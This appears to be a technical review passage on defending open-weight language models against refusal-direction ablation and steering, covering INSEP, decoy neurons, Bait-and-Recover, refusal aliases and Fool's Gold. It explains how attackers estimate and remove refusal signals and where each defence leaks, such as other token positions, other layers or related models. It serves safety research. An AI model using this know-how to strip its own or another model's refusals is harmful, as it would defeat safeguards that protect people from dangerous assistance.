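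INSEP looks for such subsets at every step by drawing 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picking the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. Activations have far more dimensions than the batch has requests, so some direction will separate almost any selection perfectly. INSEP therefore chooses an axis before it picks the requests. It whitens the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction) and takes the axis along which harmful requests lie furthest from the harmless average.

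Once every request has a position on this axis, the best selection is easy to find. Brugere and colleagues sketch a proof that the most separable subset of each group is a run of neighbouring requests. Each group of 128 sorted requests contains 65 runs of 64, so checking every pair of runs, one from each group, takes 65² = 4,225 comparisons. Without this shortcut, the search would have to cover about 10³⁷ subsets of each group.

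The variety of the training requests matters too, because INSEP can only find an exposed subset if the data contains one. Brugere and colleagues started with 1,627 harmful requests from three public collections and expanded them to 5,056 by paraphrasing requests and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. They kept only versions that had the same meaning and were still unsafe. The harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions on mostly unrelated topics.

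### Preserving refusals and answers

The easiest way to make two groups of activations overlap is to treat every request alike. INSEP prevents this with three more terms:

L = 4·d/d₀ + 4·R + 2·C + 2·P

Dividing d by its value before training, d₀, puts it on a scale similar to the other terms. R is the usual loss on the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and C is the same loss on its answers to harmless ones. Both leave out cases the original model got wrong, so training doesn't teach the model to repeat those mistakes. P trains the model to refuse after a forced compliant opening, which INSEP draws at random from a pool of 86. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

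Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen 2.5 7B with parts of the method removed. Their combined score multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm under five attacks, the worst of three measures of response quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model retains. A classifier rates harm from 0 to 1 by how far responses complied with harmful requests.

| Version | Combined score | Harm after ablation | Coherent responses | Over-refusal |
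|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.471 | 0.801 | 99.0% | 5.1% |
| Full INSEP | 0.878 | 0.052 | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Random choice of requests and layer | 0.856 | 0.110 | 99.3% | 6.6% |
| No refusal term (R) | 0.798 | 0.263 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| No forced-opening term (P) | 0.774 | 0.270 | 99.6% | 5.9% |
| No separability term | 0.705 | 0.381 | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| No separability term, random choice | 0.692 | 0.430 | 99.8% | 5.4% |
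| No harmless-answer term (C) | 0.486 | 0.030 | 58.7% | 29.2% |

Removing the separability term raised harm after ablation from 0.052 to 0.381, so the overlap contributes to the defence. But with neither the separability term nor adversarial selection, the combined score still rose from 0.471 to 0.692, about half of the full method's gain. That half must have come from training on refusals, answers and forced openings. This training alone worked as well as the full method against the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues, reducing harm from 0.576 to about 0.04.

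A low harm score can be misleading, as the last row shows. Without the harmless-answer term, harm after ablation was even lower than with full INSEP, but more than 40% of responses were incoherent and the model refused 29% of harmless requests. The combined score also varied widely across the three training runs (standard error 0.23), so some runs may have failed much worse than others.

### How INSEP differs from erasing a concept

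Researchers tried to make groups indistinguishable in a model's activations, often to stop a system from using attributes such as gender, before anyone applied the idea to refusal. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the groups' mean activations, protects against linear classifiers about as well as several rounds of INLP.

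LEACE finds the smallest edit that makes the group means equal, measured by the average squared change to the activations. For two groups, the formula in *LEACE* reduces to

h′ = h − [(h − μ)·q / (r·q)] r, with q = Σ⁻¹r

where μ is the average of all the activations, r is the difference in means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. LEACE measures the concept along q, which favours directions where activations vary little, and then subtracts along r. If activations average zero and vary equally in every direction, q equals r and the formula becomes ordinary directional ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this equivalence in general form. An attacker who ablates the refusal direction is therefore performing a kind of linear concept erasure, with refusal as the concept.

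INSEP brings the groups together along the same direction that erasure removes, but the model keeps refusing because the rest of the network adapts. Erasure edits the activations without changing the later layers, so any layer that relied on the erased signal can no longer use it. INSEP changes the weights gradually while R and C preserve the model's behaviour, so the model has to base its refusals on information outside the removed direction.

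Brugere and colleagues argue that LEACE or INLP would remove refusal itself. This is likely in ordinary chat models, where ablation usually removes refusal, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a non-linear predictor may still recover a concept after linear erasure. A model that already read refusal non-linearly could therefore keep refusing.

### Where refusal goes

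To see what remained after training, Brugere and colleagues measured how well the difference-in-means direction and the whitened direction (the q in the LEACE formula) separated harmful from harmless requests in one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Separation is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also removed each direction and measured the harm.

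| Model | Direction | Separation | Harm after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Original | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

After INSEP, the usual direction no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but another linear measurement, the whitened direction, still did so almost perfectly. Harmfulness therefore remained a linear signal, and a developer monitoring activations could still use the whitened direction too.

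A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, which vary independently within each group, with variance 8 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Along the difference in means, (1,1)/√2, the squared gap is 2 and each group's variance is 4.01, so d is about 0.25. Along the second coordinate, d is 1/0.04 = 25. The large variation in the first coordinate hides a small but very reliable difference in the second, and whitening recovers it.

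Removing the whitened direction did not stop the defended model from refusing, so the direction does not control refusal by itself. The direction also separated harmful from harmless requests at the first layer of the original model, before much processing had happened. Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks the content of requests. This is plausible because the harmful and harmless requests in their data covered different topics, which alone could separate them.

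They also trained non-linear classifiers on the same activations, and these classifiers separated the groups with scores of about 0.95 to 1.00. These results are weak evidence about refusal, because a linear classifier did as well or nearly as well, and nobody tested whether changing what the non-linear classifiers detected would change the model's behaviour.

If a model still refuses after ablation along the exact difference in means, the signal it relies on could still be linear. The ablation makes the two means equal, so the LEACE guarantee against linear predictors applies, but only at the layer and token where the means are equal. The attack removes one direction throughout the network, while the difference in means can change from layer to layer, and attention can bring in information from earlier tokens.

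INSEP also makes the attacker's estimate less precise. In the original Llama 3.2 1B, estimates from separate sets of 300 requests per group had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. After INSEP, the average was about 0.8, so removing one estimate can leave part of the true difference behind. Pure noise would give a similarity near 0, so a small, consistent difference probably remains, though it may have little to do with refusal.

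The clearest evidence that refusal lies partly elsewhere is that a linear attack can still use some of the refusal signal at token positions INSEP did not cover. INSEP normally trains only on the last token of a request. When the attacker estimated the direction one token earlier, harm rose from 0.039 to 0.128. It reached 0.328 when the attacker could choose both the layer and the position, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on the last five positions reduced the 0.328 to 0.133.

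Changing the attacker's data made less difference. With requests from a collection that INSEP had not trained on, the estimated direction separated the groups slightly better, with a score of 0.65. Removing it produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the same attack on the undefended model. The defence therefore still worked when the attacker used unfamiliar requests but estimated the refusal direction from the difference in means, as before.

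Refusal could still depend on a few linear directions that differ between kinds of request, on signals in other layers, or on a combination of features that no single linear measurement captures. Brugere and colleagues did not identify which. They also did not test an attacker who searches the defended model for directions based on their effect on refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models.

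## Decoy signals that mislead the attacker's estimate

INSEP shrinks the difference that an attacker measures between harmful and harmless requests. A developer can also leave the refusal signal where it is and add a much larger difference in an unrelated direction, so that the attacker measures and removes this decoy instead. The developer can add the decoy by editing a few weights, which takes much less compute than retraining. This defence suits only a model's first release, because anyone with an unedited copy can use it to estimate the true refusal direction.

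### Building a decoy from spare neurons

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, build their decoys from neurons that contribute little to the model's output. In the models they studied, each neuron has two reading vectors and one writing vector. It takes the dot product of the activation with each reading vector, passes one result through a gate that nearly blocks negative values, multiplies the two results and writes the product along its writing vector. Muhamed and colleagues point both reading vectors along the refusal direction, so both dot products measure the strength of the refusal signal, a. They point the writing vector along a direction u that is perpendicular to refusal. The neuron then adds

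s·β·a²·σ(βa)·u

to the residual stream. Here s and β are positive constants, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive a, σ is close to 1 and the decoy grows like a². If s and β are both 1, a refusal signal of 1 produces a decoy of 0.7, a signal of 4 produces one of 15.7, and a signal of −4 produces one of only 0.3. A harmful request with four times the refusal signal of a harmless one therefore gets more than 20 times the decoy.

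In Llama 3 8B, the standard version edits one neuron in each of nine layers. Muhamed and colleagues choose u by gradient descent on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, keeping the model's other weights fixed. The loss has four parts:

- a refusal loss, which is the usual loss on refusals of harmful requests
- a retention loss, which penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests
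- a confusion loss, which estimates the difference in means on the edited model, removes it, and penalises any effect this has on the output
- a first-word loss, which requires a refusing first token such as "Sorry" to score higher than a complying one such as "Sure"

Without the first-word loss, the model can begin with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switch to a refusal mid-sentence. This satisfies a loss averaged over the whole response but makes real compliance more likely.

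### How strong the decoy has to be

Suppose the attacker removes k directions. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, at a given layer and token,

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

The overlap measures how closely the removed directions align with refusal. It is 0 if the removed directions are perpendicular to refusal and 1 if they include a refusal direction. σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy direction. ρ is the greatest strength that the rest of the attacker's measurements have along any one direction, and ρ_R is the same figure for the part of the rest that carries refusal. The bound requires σ_k to be larger than ρ and the decoys to be exactly perpendicular to refusal. The decoys then add nothing to the bound's numerator, and the rest of the measurements can cancel at most ρ of the decoys' strength.

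Let ρ_R = 1 and ρ = 2. A single decoy of strength 12 limits the overlap to 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1 if the attacker removes one direction. If the attacker removes two, σ₂ is 0 and the bound no longer limits the overlap. If the developer divides the same energy (the sum of the squared strengths) equally among four decoys, each has strength 6, since 12² = 4 × 6². The overlap is then at most 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25 for an attacker who removes up to four directions. With sixteen decoys, the strength falls to 3 and the bound rises to 1, which gives no protection. Covering more directions therefore weakens the protection against an attacker who removes only one.

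If added neurons all read the same signal, their outputs rise and fall together and act as a single decoy direction. Muhamed and colleagues therefore gave each neuron a slightly different reading vector. With four neurons in each layer, the decoy strengths were 82.6, 5.6, 1.6 and 1.2. These are still very uneven, with a stable rank of about 1.01, whereas equal strengths would give 4.

The test results only partly match the theory. As predicted, removing a single direction succeeded more often as neurons were added, rising from 10% of harmful requests with one neuron per layer to 21% with two and 27% with four, but the rate fell to 14% with eight. Removing sixteen directions succeeded on 5% of requests with one neuron and 2% with two or more. In a separate test of the single-decoy defence, however, removing sixteen directions succeeded on 39% of requests, and removing 32 succeeded on 79%,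 about the same as for the undefended model. The gap between 5% and 39% for similar defences is much larger than the drop from 5% to 2% from adding neurons.

### Why a small overlap is not enough

The bound limits the overlap between the attacker's direction and refusal, but an activation can lose its whole refusal signal even when that overlap is small. Suppose harmless requests lie at the origin and every harmful request lies at (1,12), where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is the decoy. The difference in means has an overlap of only 1/√145 ≈ 0.08 with refusal, but removing it moves harmful requests to (0,0) because they extend so far along that direction. Muhamed and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that compliance rises at most in proportion to the overlap.

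Linear decoys fail because the attacker can remove the decoy and the refusal signal together. If the decoy is always four times the refusal signal, requests with refusal signals of 2 and 4 lie at (2,8) and (4,16), on one line through the origin. The attacker's estimate, the difference in means, lies along that line, so removing it erases both signals. Muhamed and colleagues tried such a decoy, and the attack succeeded on 92% of harmful requests, compared with 80% for the undefended model in a comparable test. When they instead rotated the refusal signal to a new direction, the attack still succeeded on 68%, because the attacker measured the new direction.

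A decoy that grows as a² puts the same two requests at (2,4) and (4,16). They no longer lie on one line through the origin, so removing the direction of the difference in means, (3,10), leaves them at about (0.7,−0.2) and (−0.7,0.2). Their average refusal signal is still zero, the same as for harmless requests, so the curve alone can't explain why the defence works so well.

A better explanation may be that the decoy and most of the refusal signal enter the residual stream at different layers. Suppose an early layer produces a refusal signal of 1 and a decoy of 12, written (1,12), and later layers add 4 to the refusal signal, giving (5,12). The attacker estimates a direction at each layer and removes them all. The early removal erases (1,12). If the later layers can still detect that the request is harmful, they add (4,0). But the attacker estimated the direction there with the decoy present,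 as (5,12)/13, so removing it leaves (3.4,−1.4), which retains 85% of the new refusal signal. The linear decoy had no such advantage because every layer that added to the refusal signal also added the decoy in the same proportion.

The effect of placement fits this account. In Qwen3 8B, removal succeeded on 80% of requests when the decoys were among the layers that control refusal, and on 35% when they were in earlier layers. Decoys among the layers that control refusal can also disrupt it when there is no attack. In Gemma 2, they reduced the refusal rate from 93% to 68%.

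### Standard tests and cost

In Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the average success rate of the standard removal attack from 85.1% to 1.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, but removing a separate direction associated with mistaken refusals raised this to 99.2% without weakening the defence. Muhamed and colleagues repeated the comparison in five other model families. The table shows attack success rates after removal.

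| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ReFAT | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

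The decoys are the only defence in the table with a rate below 10% in every model. Their rate also stayed below 10% in seven other models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. For the five models other than Llama 3, Muhamed and colleagues trained the competing defences themselves and tried only a few settings for each, so specialists might get better results from them.

Some of the zeros are misleading. The Yi models with circuit breakers and RepBend answered 50% and 44% of harmful requests when nobody attacked them, more than the undefended model's 27%. Their zeros after the attack probably mean it stopped them from writing usable answers. The same attack lowered the score of Llama 3 with ReFAT on a ten-point conversation test from 7.4 to 2.5. The score of a version with eight decoy neurons per layer rose from 7.7 to 8.0, as one would expect if the attack had removed something the model didn't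 need.

The decoy results for Mistral are also hard to interpret. Without an attack, the share of its responses to harmful requests that contained a standard refusal phrase fell from 58% to 18% after the edit. But on another set of harmful requests, judges found that compliance fell from 41% to 6%. The edited model may have been avoiding harmful answers without giving an ordinary refusal.

One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Muhamed and colleagues therefore estimate that it is 30 to 450 times faster. Finding good settings takes about an hour for each of the main models, because they tried 15 settings with the decoy overwriting the neuron's original weights and 15 with the decoy added to them. They found no rule for predicting which version works better. In GLM-4, the attack success rate was 2% with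 overwriting and 48% with adding, while in Mistral it was 42% with overwriting and 0% with adding.

They also removed or changed parts of the method in Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.8% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 15.3% |
| Decoy added to the original weights | 16.5% |
| No retention loss | 22.4% |
| No first-word loss | 41.8% |
| No confusion loss | 43.2% |
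| Random perpendicular decoys, no optimisation | 72.3% |

Random decoys barely helped, so a large perpendicular signal is not enough by itself. The confusion loss matters because it tests each candidate decoy against a simulated attack. This is similar to ReFAT, except that it adjusts only the decoy.

An attacker can't overcome the decoy by collecting more data. With 32 to 1,024 requests of each kind, the attack succeeded 6% to 12% of the time, with no upward trend. More requests reduce random error in the estimate, but the decoy shifts the average. Attempts to find the edited neurons and switch them off before removal raised the success rate to at most 17%. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons have an unusual pattern of weights that a more specific search might detect. They describe a way to disguise this pattern but did not use it in the models they tested.

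### Corrupting one layer and repairing the next

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts an activation where the attacker reads it and repairs the damage one layer later. A small set of added weights, the bait, reads the refusal signal and writes against it. A second set in the next layer, the recovery, restores what the activation would have been without the bait. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

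- the separability of harmful and harmless requests after the bait
- the distance between the repaired activation and the original one
- a penalty if the bait changes the activation by less than 20% of its length

The first and third objectives train only the bait, while the second trains only the recovery. Otherwise, training could satisfy the second objective by shrinking the bait to zero.

An attacker can read any layer, so if the signal is restored in the next layer, the attacker could apparently read it there instead. The training therefore runs twice. The first run puts baits in every other layer of a chosen band, and the second starts from the resulting model and puts baits in the layers between.

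The evaluation used an automated attack that tries many edits and keeps the one that removes the most refusals without changing the model's ordinary predictions too much. Across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the best edit left an average refusal rate of 16.25% in the original models and 71.75% in the defended ones. MMLU scores barely changed. However, the defence made Qwen3 4B easier to attack under a stricter limit on changes to predictions, where the attack left 97% of refusals in the original model and 78% in the defended one.

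The most effective attacks on the defended models usually applied one direction throughout the network. The attacker could have taken that direction from a layer outside the baited layers, where the signal was still clean. The tests did not include other ways of estimating the direction, which is a serious gap because the defence works by spoiling one particular estimate.

### Giving the refusal signal an alias

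Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the signal itself. For one refusal direction r̂ and a random vector v, the method changes the output y of a matrix that writes to the residual stream into

y′ = y − (y·r̂)r̂ + (y·r̂)v

The subtraction is ordinary directional ablation. The last term adds the same amount of signal along v, the alias. Later matrices would no longer process this signal as refusal, so Truong adjusts them to give roughly the same outputs as before.

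A single alias would hide very little, because the difference in means would then point along the alias. For example, if r̂ = (1,0,0) and v = (0,0,1), an output of (4,1,0) becomes (0,1,4). With the settings Truong used for Llama 3 8B, the alias is about 1.6 times as long as r̂, so the signal is no weaker than before. The protection more plausibly comes from using different aliases in different layers, because a direction measured at one layer then doesn't match the aliases in the others.

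Truong scored how strongly each model tended to refuse, with higher scores meaning more refusal.

| Model | Refusal score after abliteration | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 5.69 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, aliases | 7.85 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | −16.01 | 74.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, aliases | −1.31 | 69.3% | 33.6% |

The gain was 2.16 points in Llama 3 and 14.70 in Gemma 2. These gains are hard to interpret because Truong does not report how many harmful requests the models answered after the attack. Gemma 2 still had a negative score with the defence, which also reduced its mathematics score by two-fifths. Llama 3 kept a clearly positive score even without the defence, which suggests that the attack was weak. Truong tested only this attack and notes that aliases make the refusal signal harder to find without making it stronger.

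### Letting the attack succeed but spoiling the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and trains the model to respond afterwards with plausible but wrong answers as decoys. The aim is to make the altered model untrustworthy for dangerous procedures, where acting on a wrong answer has serious consequences.

Training repeatedly simulates abliteration, an attack that removes refusal. During the simulated attack, the model learns to answer chemical and biological requests with responses that contain a critical error. When refusal is intact, it learns to keep its original refusals and its usual predictions on harmless requests. After the first stage, Russinovich samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

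A controlled experiment shows that training can tie a model's behaviour to the attack in this way. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to write a harmless marker in response to certain requests. When the training simulated the attack, the marker appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after it. Without the simulation, the marker appeared in 78.31% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after it.

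Russinovich then trained eight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the largest of which is much bigger than the models in most of this research. Seven met the targets set in advance. When these seven were attacked, another language model judged 51% to 90% of their answers to be fatally flawed, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence. Many models still gave at least one correct version of each detail if sampled often enough, so Russinovich tested an attacker who combines 64 answers to the same request.

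| Model | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, defended | Requests with a fully usable procedure after combining 64 answers, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

The last column is based on only 24 requests per model. For Qwen3 14B, combining answers recovered a usable procedure for 2 of them, compared with 18 without the defence. For Qwen3.5 27B, the defence largely failed. Outside information also weakens the defence. Further training on another model's answers reduced the share of flawed answers from Qwen3 14B from 83% to 30%.

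Deliberate errors are risky because a wrong procedure can be more dangerous than a correct one. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers possibly increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an altered copy for legitimate reasons may also receive confident falsehoods. The usual attack success rate does not measure any of this, because a judge that checks only for compliance would rate the attack as almost completely successful.

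### Whether hiding a signal distributes it

The most direct test of whether a defence has distributed the refusal signal would be to remove the original model's refusal direction from the defended model. If the model then stopped refusing, the defence would only have hidden the signal.

Muhamed and colleagues exclude an attacker who has the original model, so their tests don't show how well the defence would work against one. There is little reason to expect their method to produce a distributed signal, because it leaves the weights that produce refusal almost untouched, and even the decoys lie mostly along one direction. They also tried editing the weights to distribute refusal over eight random directions, but dropped this after poor results in early tests. An attacker who kept re-estimating the direction on the altered model reached a 65% success rate against their decoys.

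Attackers may not need the original model to find the true direction. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, a direction taken from a related model removed more refusals from Llama 2 7B than Llama 2's own direction did. Many open-weight models are closely related to others, such as earlier versions or models trained from the same base, and a decoy in one release does not hide the signal in the others.

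Brugere and colleagues criticise earlier defences for leaving harmful and harmless requests separable, and Muhamed and colleagues' decoys make the two kinds of request even easier to separate. A developer could use the added difference to detect harmful requests.

Aliases come closer to a distributed representation, because an attacker who knows how the defence works still has to find several of them. Fool's Gold may distribute a different behaviour, the tendency to answer falsely. Russinovich searched for a direction whose removal would stop the false answers. Even with labels showing which answers were false, the best candidate did only about 9 percentage points better than a random direction. That tendency therefore seems harder to remove than refusal usually is, perhaps because training tied it to the model's ability to answer at all.

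## Resistance to steering, and what it costs the developer

A model that still refuses harmful requests after its refusal signal is removed may be vulnerable to steering, which adds a vector to its activations. If it resists steering by attackers, it may also resist its developer's corrections.

### Why resisting removal is not resisting addition

Removing a direction takes away only an activation's component along it, whereas an attacker who steers chooses how far to move the activation. In the earlier example, the three kinds of harmful request lie at (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), and harmless requests lie at the origin. Suppose the model refuses when the largest coordinate is greater than 1. Removing the mean direction leaves each harmful request with a largest coordinate of 2, so the model still refuses. Steering along the same direction by subtracting (2,2,2) from every activation leaves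 (1,−2,−2) and its two counterparts, so the model answers all three kinds of request.

The stronger push also moves harmless requests to (−2,−2,−2), far from where they normally lie. This damages the model's answers, and that damage limits steering in practice. A defence could succeed by ensuring that any push strong enough to stop refusals also ruins the text.

No defence can block steering completely. If a model answers anything, some activations lead to an answer, and for any harmful request there is a vector that moves its activation to one of them. The attacker's difficulty is finding one vector that works for many requests and keeps enough information about each topic for a useful answer. Building a model for reliable control may add little resistance to attack. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained so that its developer could control it reliably.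 In tests on 50 concepts, an attacker who subtracted a concept's direction could weaken that control about as much as they could weaken ordinary steering.

Steering vectors chosen for harmless purposes can also affect refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors partly align with the refusal direction and consistently shift the attack success rate. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing the refusal component from such a vector did not fully restore safety. A steering vector can evidently weaken refusal in ways that the usual refusal direction does not capture.

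### How the training method shapes refusal across layers

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared how three training methods affect refusal and steering. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each one with:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers
- fine-tuning on reasoning chains, in which the examples explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding
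- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one

Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and some of its effects may come from that difference in data. Each table cell gives the success rate of adversarial prompts, then the rate of over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

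| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning chains | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against adversarial prompts, but the models it produced refused about a third of the harmless requests.

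Nguyen and colleagues then measured the difference in means at each layer and divided it by the average activation length there, because activations grow as they pass through the network. After supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this relative size peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, then fell. After training on reasoning chains, it rose gradually in both models without a sharp peak. In Gemma, however, ORPO made the signal unusually large in the late layers.

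The refusal directions also depended on the training method. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning chains. The study did not test ablation, so it doesn't show whether the more gradual rise makes refusal harder to remove.

To find the layers that control refusal, the researchers ran a harmful request, replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless request, and measured how far the scores shifted from refusing words to complying ones. The late layers had the largest effect in every model. The researchers call these "execution layers" and call the layers where the refusal direction is relatively largest "recognition layers".

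Gemma came closest to spreading refusal over many components. After supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, every component tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47, on a scale where 1 means that replacing the component produces the harmless behaviour in full. In Llama trained on reasoning chains, the small network in a single late layer had an effect of 0.90.

### What steering changed

Most of the steering experiments pushed the models towards refusal, as a developer might. The table shows how the strongest push affected the success of adversarial prompts and scores on a 200-question sample of MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

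| Model and training | Layers steered | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, supervised | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning chains | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning chains | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
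| Qwen, supervised | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering works better at recognition layers. The Qwen model trained with ORPO is an exception, and in both Qwen models the gain came with a large loss of knowledge. The comparison may also favour recognition layers because activations are larger in later layers, where most of the execution layers are, so a steering vector of the same size changes them proportionally less. Each figure comes from a single run on 250 adversarial prompts, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

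Steering had very different effects in two other cases. In Qwen trained on reasoning chains, the recognition and execution layers coincided, and steering barely changed the attack success rate (32.4% to 30.8%). In Llama, steering at half the strength used in the table reduced MMLU scores to between 0% and 4% under all three training methods.

The closest test to an attack was steering away from refusal, which the researchers tried as a way to reduce over-refusal. In Gemma trained with ORPO, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, while attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. MMLU scores held steady in both. The Gemma result looks like resistance to moderate steering, but an attacker could steer more strongly or choose a vector that targets harmful requests.

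Smaller corrections mostly failed. Pushing on one attention head, a single unit of an attention module, hardly changed attack success in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning. In the ORPO version, a push away from refusal slightly raised over-refusal, from 30.8% to 33.2%. These corrections probably failed because other components carry the same signal and make up for the change. The same treatment made Llama's output repetitive, but this sometimes happened even when the push was set to zero, so the method partly caused the repetition.

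The study ends with a trade-off among three goals: refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should not harm the model's abilities, and developers should be able to correct mistakes with small, local edits. None of the training methods achieved all three without some drawback.

Spreading refusal over many components clearly makes it harder to correct through one of them. The rest of the trade-off is less well supported. The study lists over-refusal as a drawback of ORPO, and longer answers that take more compute to generate as a drawback of reasoning chains, but neither is a failure of the three properties as defined. Gemma trained with ORPO had evenly spread refusal, kept its MMLU score under steering, and responded when the researchers steered whole layers to reduce over-refusal. It only lacked a single component through which refusal could be corrected. The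 trade-off therefore describes only the nine small models studied, and a different training method might avoid it.

### When steering backfires

A vector meant to strengthen refusal can weaken it instead. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the vector that lies along directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. They measure the effect of a steering vector v by its average loss

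L(v) = −log p(first word of the desired response)

The matrix H of second derivatives of the loss L describes how strongly the loss curves. A change of size s along a unit vector u alters the loss by about ½s²·uᵀHu, plus any change due to the slope. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the most curvature "sharp".

Suppose a vector of length one has 4% of its squared length along a direction with curvature 1,000 and the other 96% along a direction with curvature 1. The high-curvature part contributes ½ × 0.04 × 1,000 = 20 to the curvature term, and the rest contributes ½ × 0.96 × 1 = 0.48. In the models tested, the high-curvature part made up 1% to 5% of the squared length, and the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

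Azizi and colleagues tested four behaviours, including refusal, at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they steered with only the sharp part, the wrong first word became more likely than the right one on more than half the inputs in all 36 combinations. But random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most combinations, so the result is notable only where the sharp part had a higher rate than that. For refusal, the sharp part's rate was 97% to 100% in Llama and Qwen but only 61% to 72% in Mistral.

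The effect on complete answers is more convincing. The standard vector for strengthening refusal reduced Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the same vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. In Llama, the standard vector reduced the rate from 62% to between 24% and 52%, while the vector without the sharp part raised it to between 74% and 76%.

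Sharp directions were of little use to an attacker. Subtracting the sharp part alone made Qwen comply fully with 2% of harmful requests and give incoherent partial answers to another 40%, while Llama refused every request. Subtracting the cleaned vector worked best. Qwen then failed to refuse 80% of requests, compared with 68% for the standard vector, and Llama failed to refuse 40 of 100, compared with 33. Sensitivity to noise may therefore spoil a careless attack, but it gives little protection against an attacker who corrects the vector, and the same correction helps a developer.

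### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

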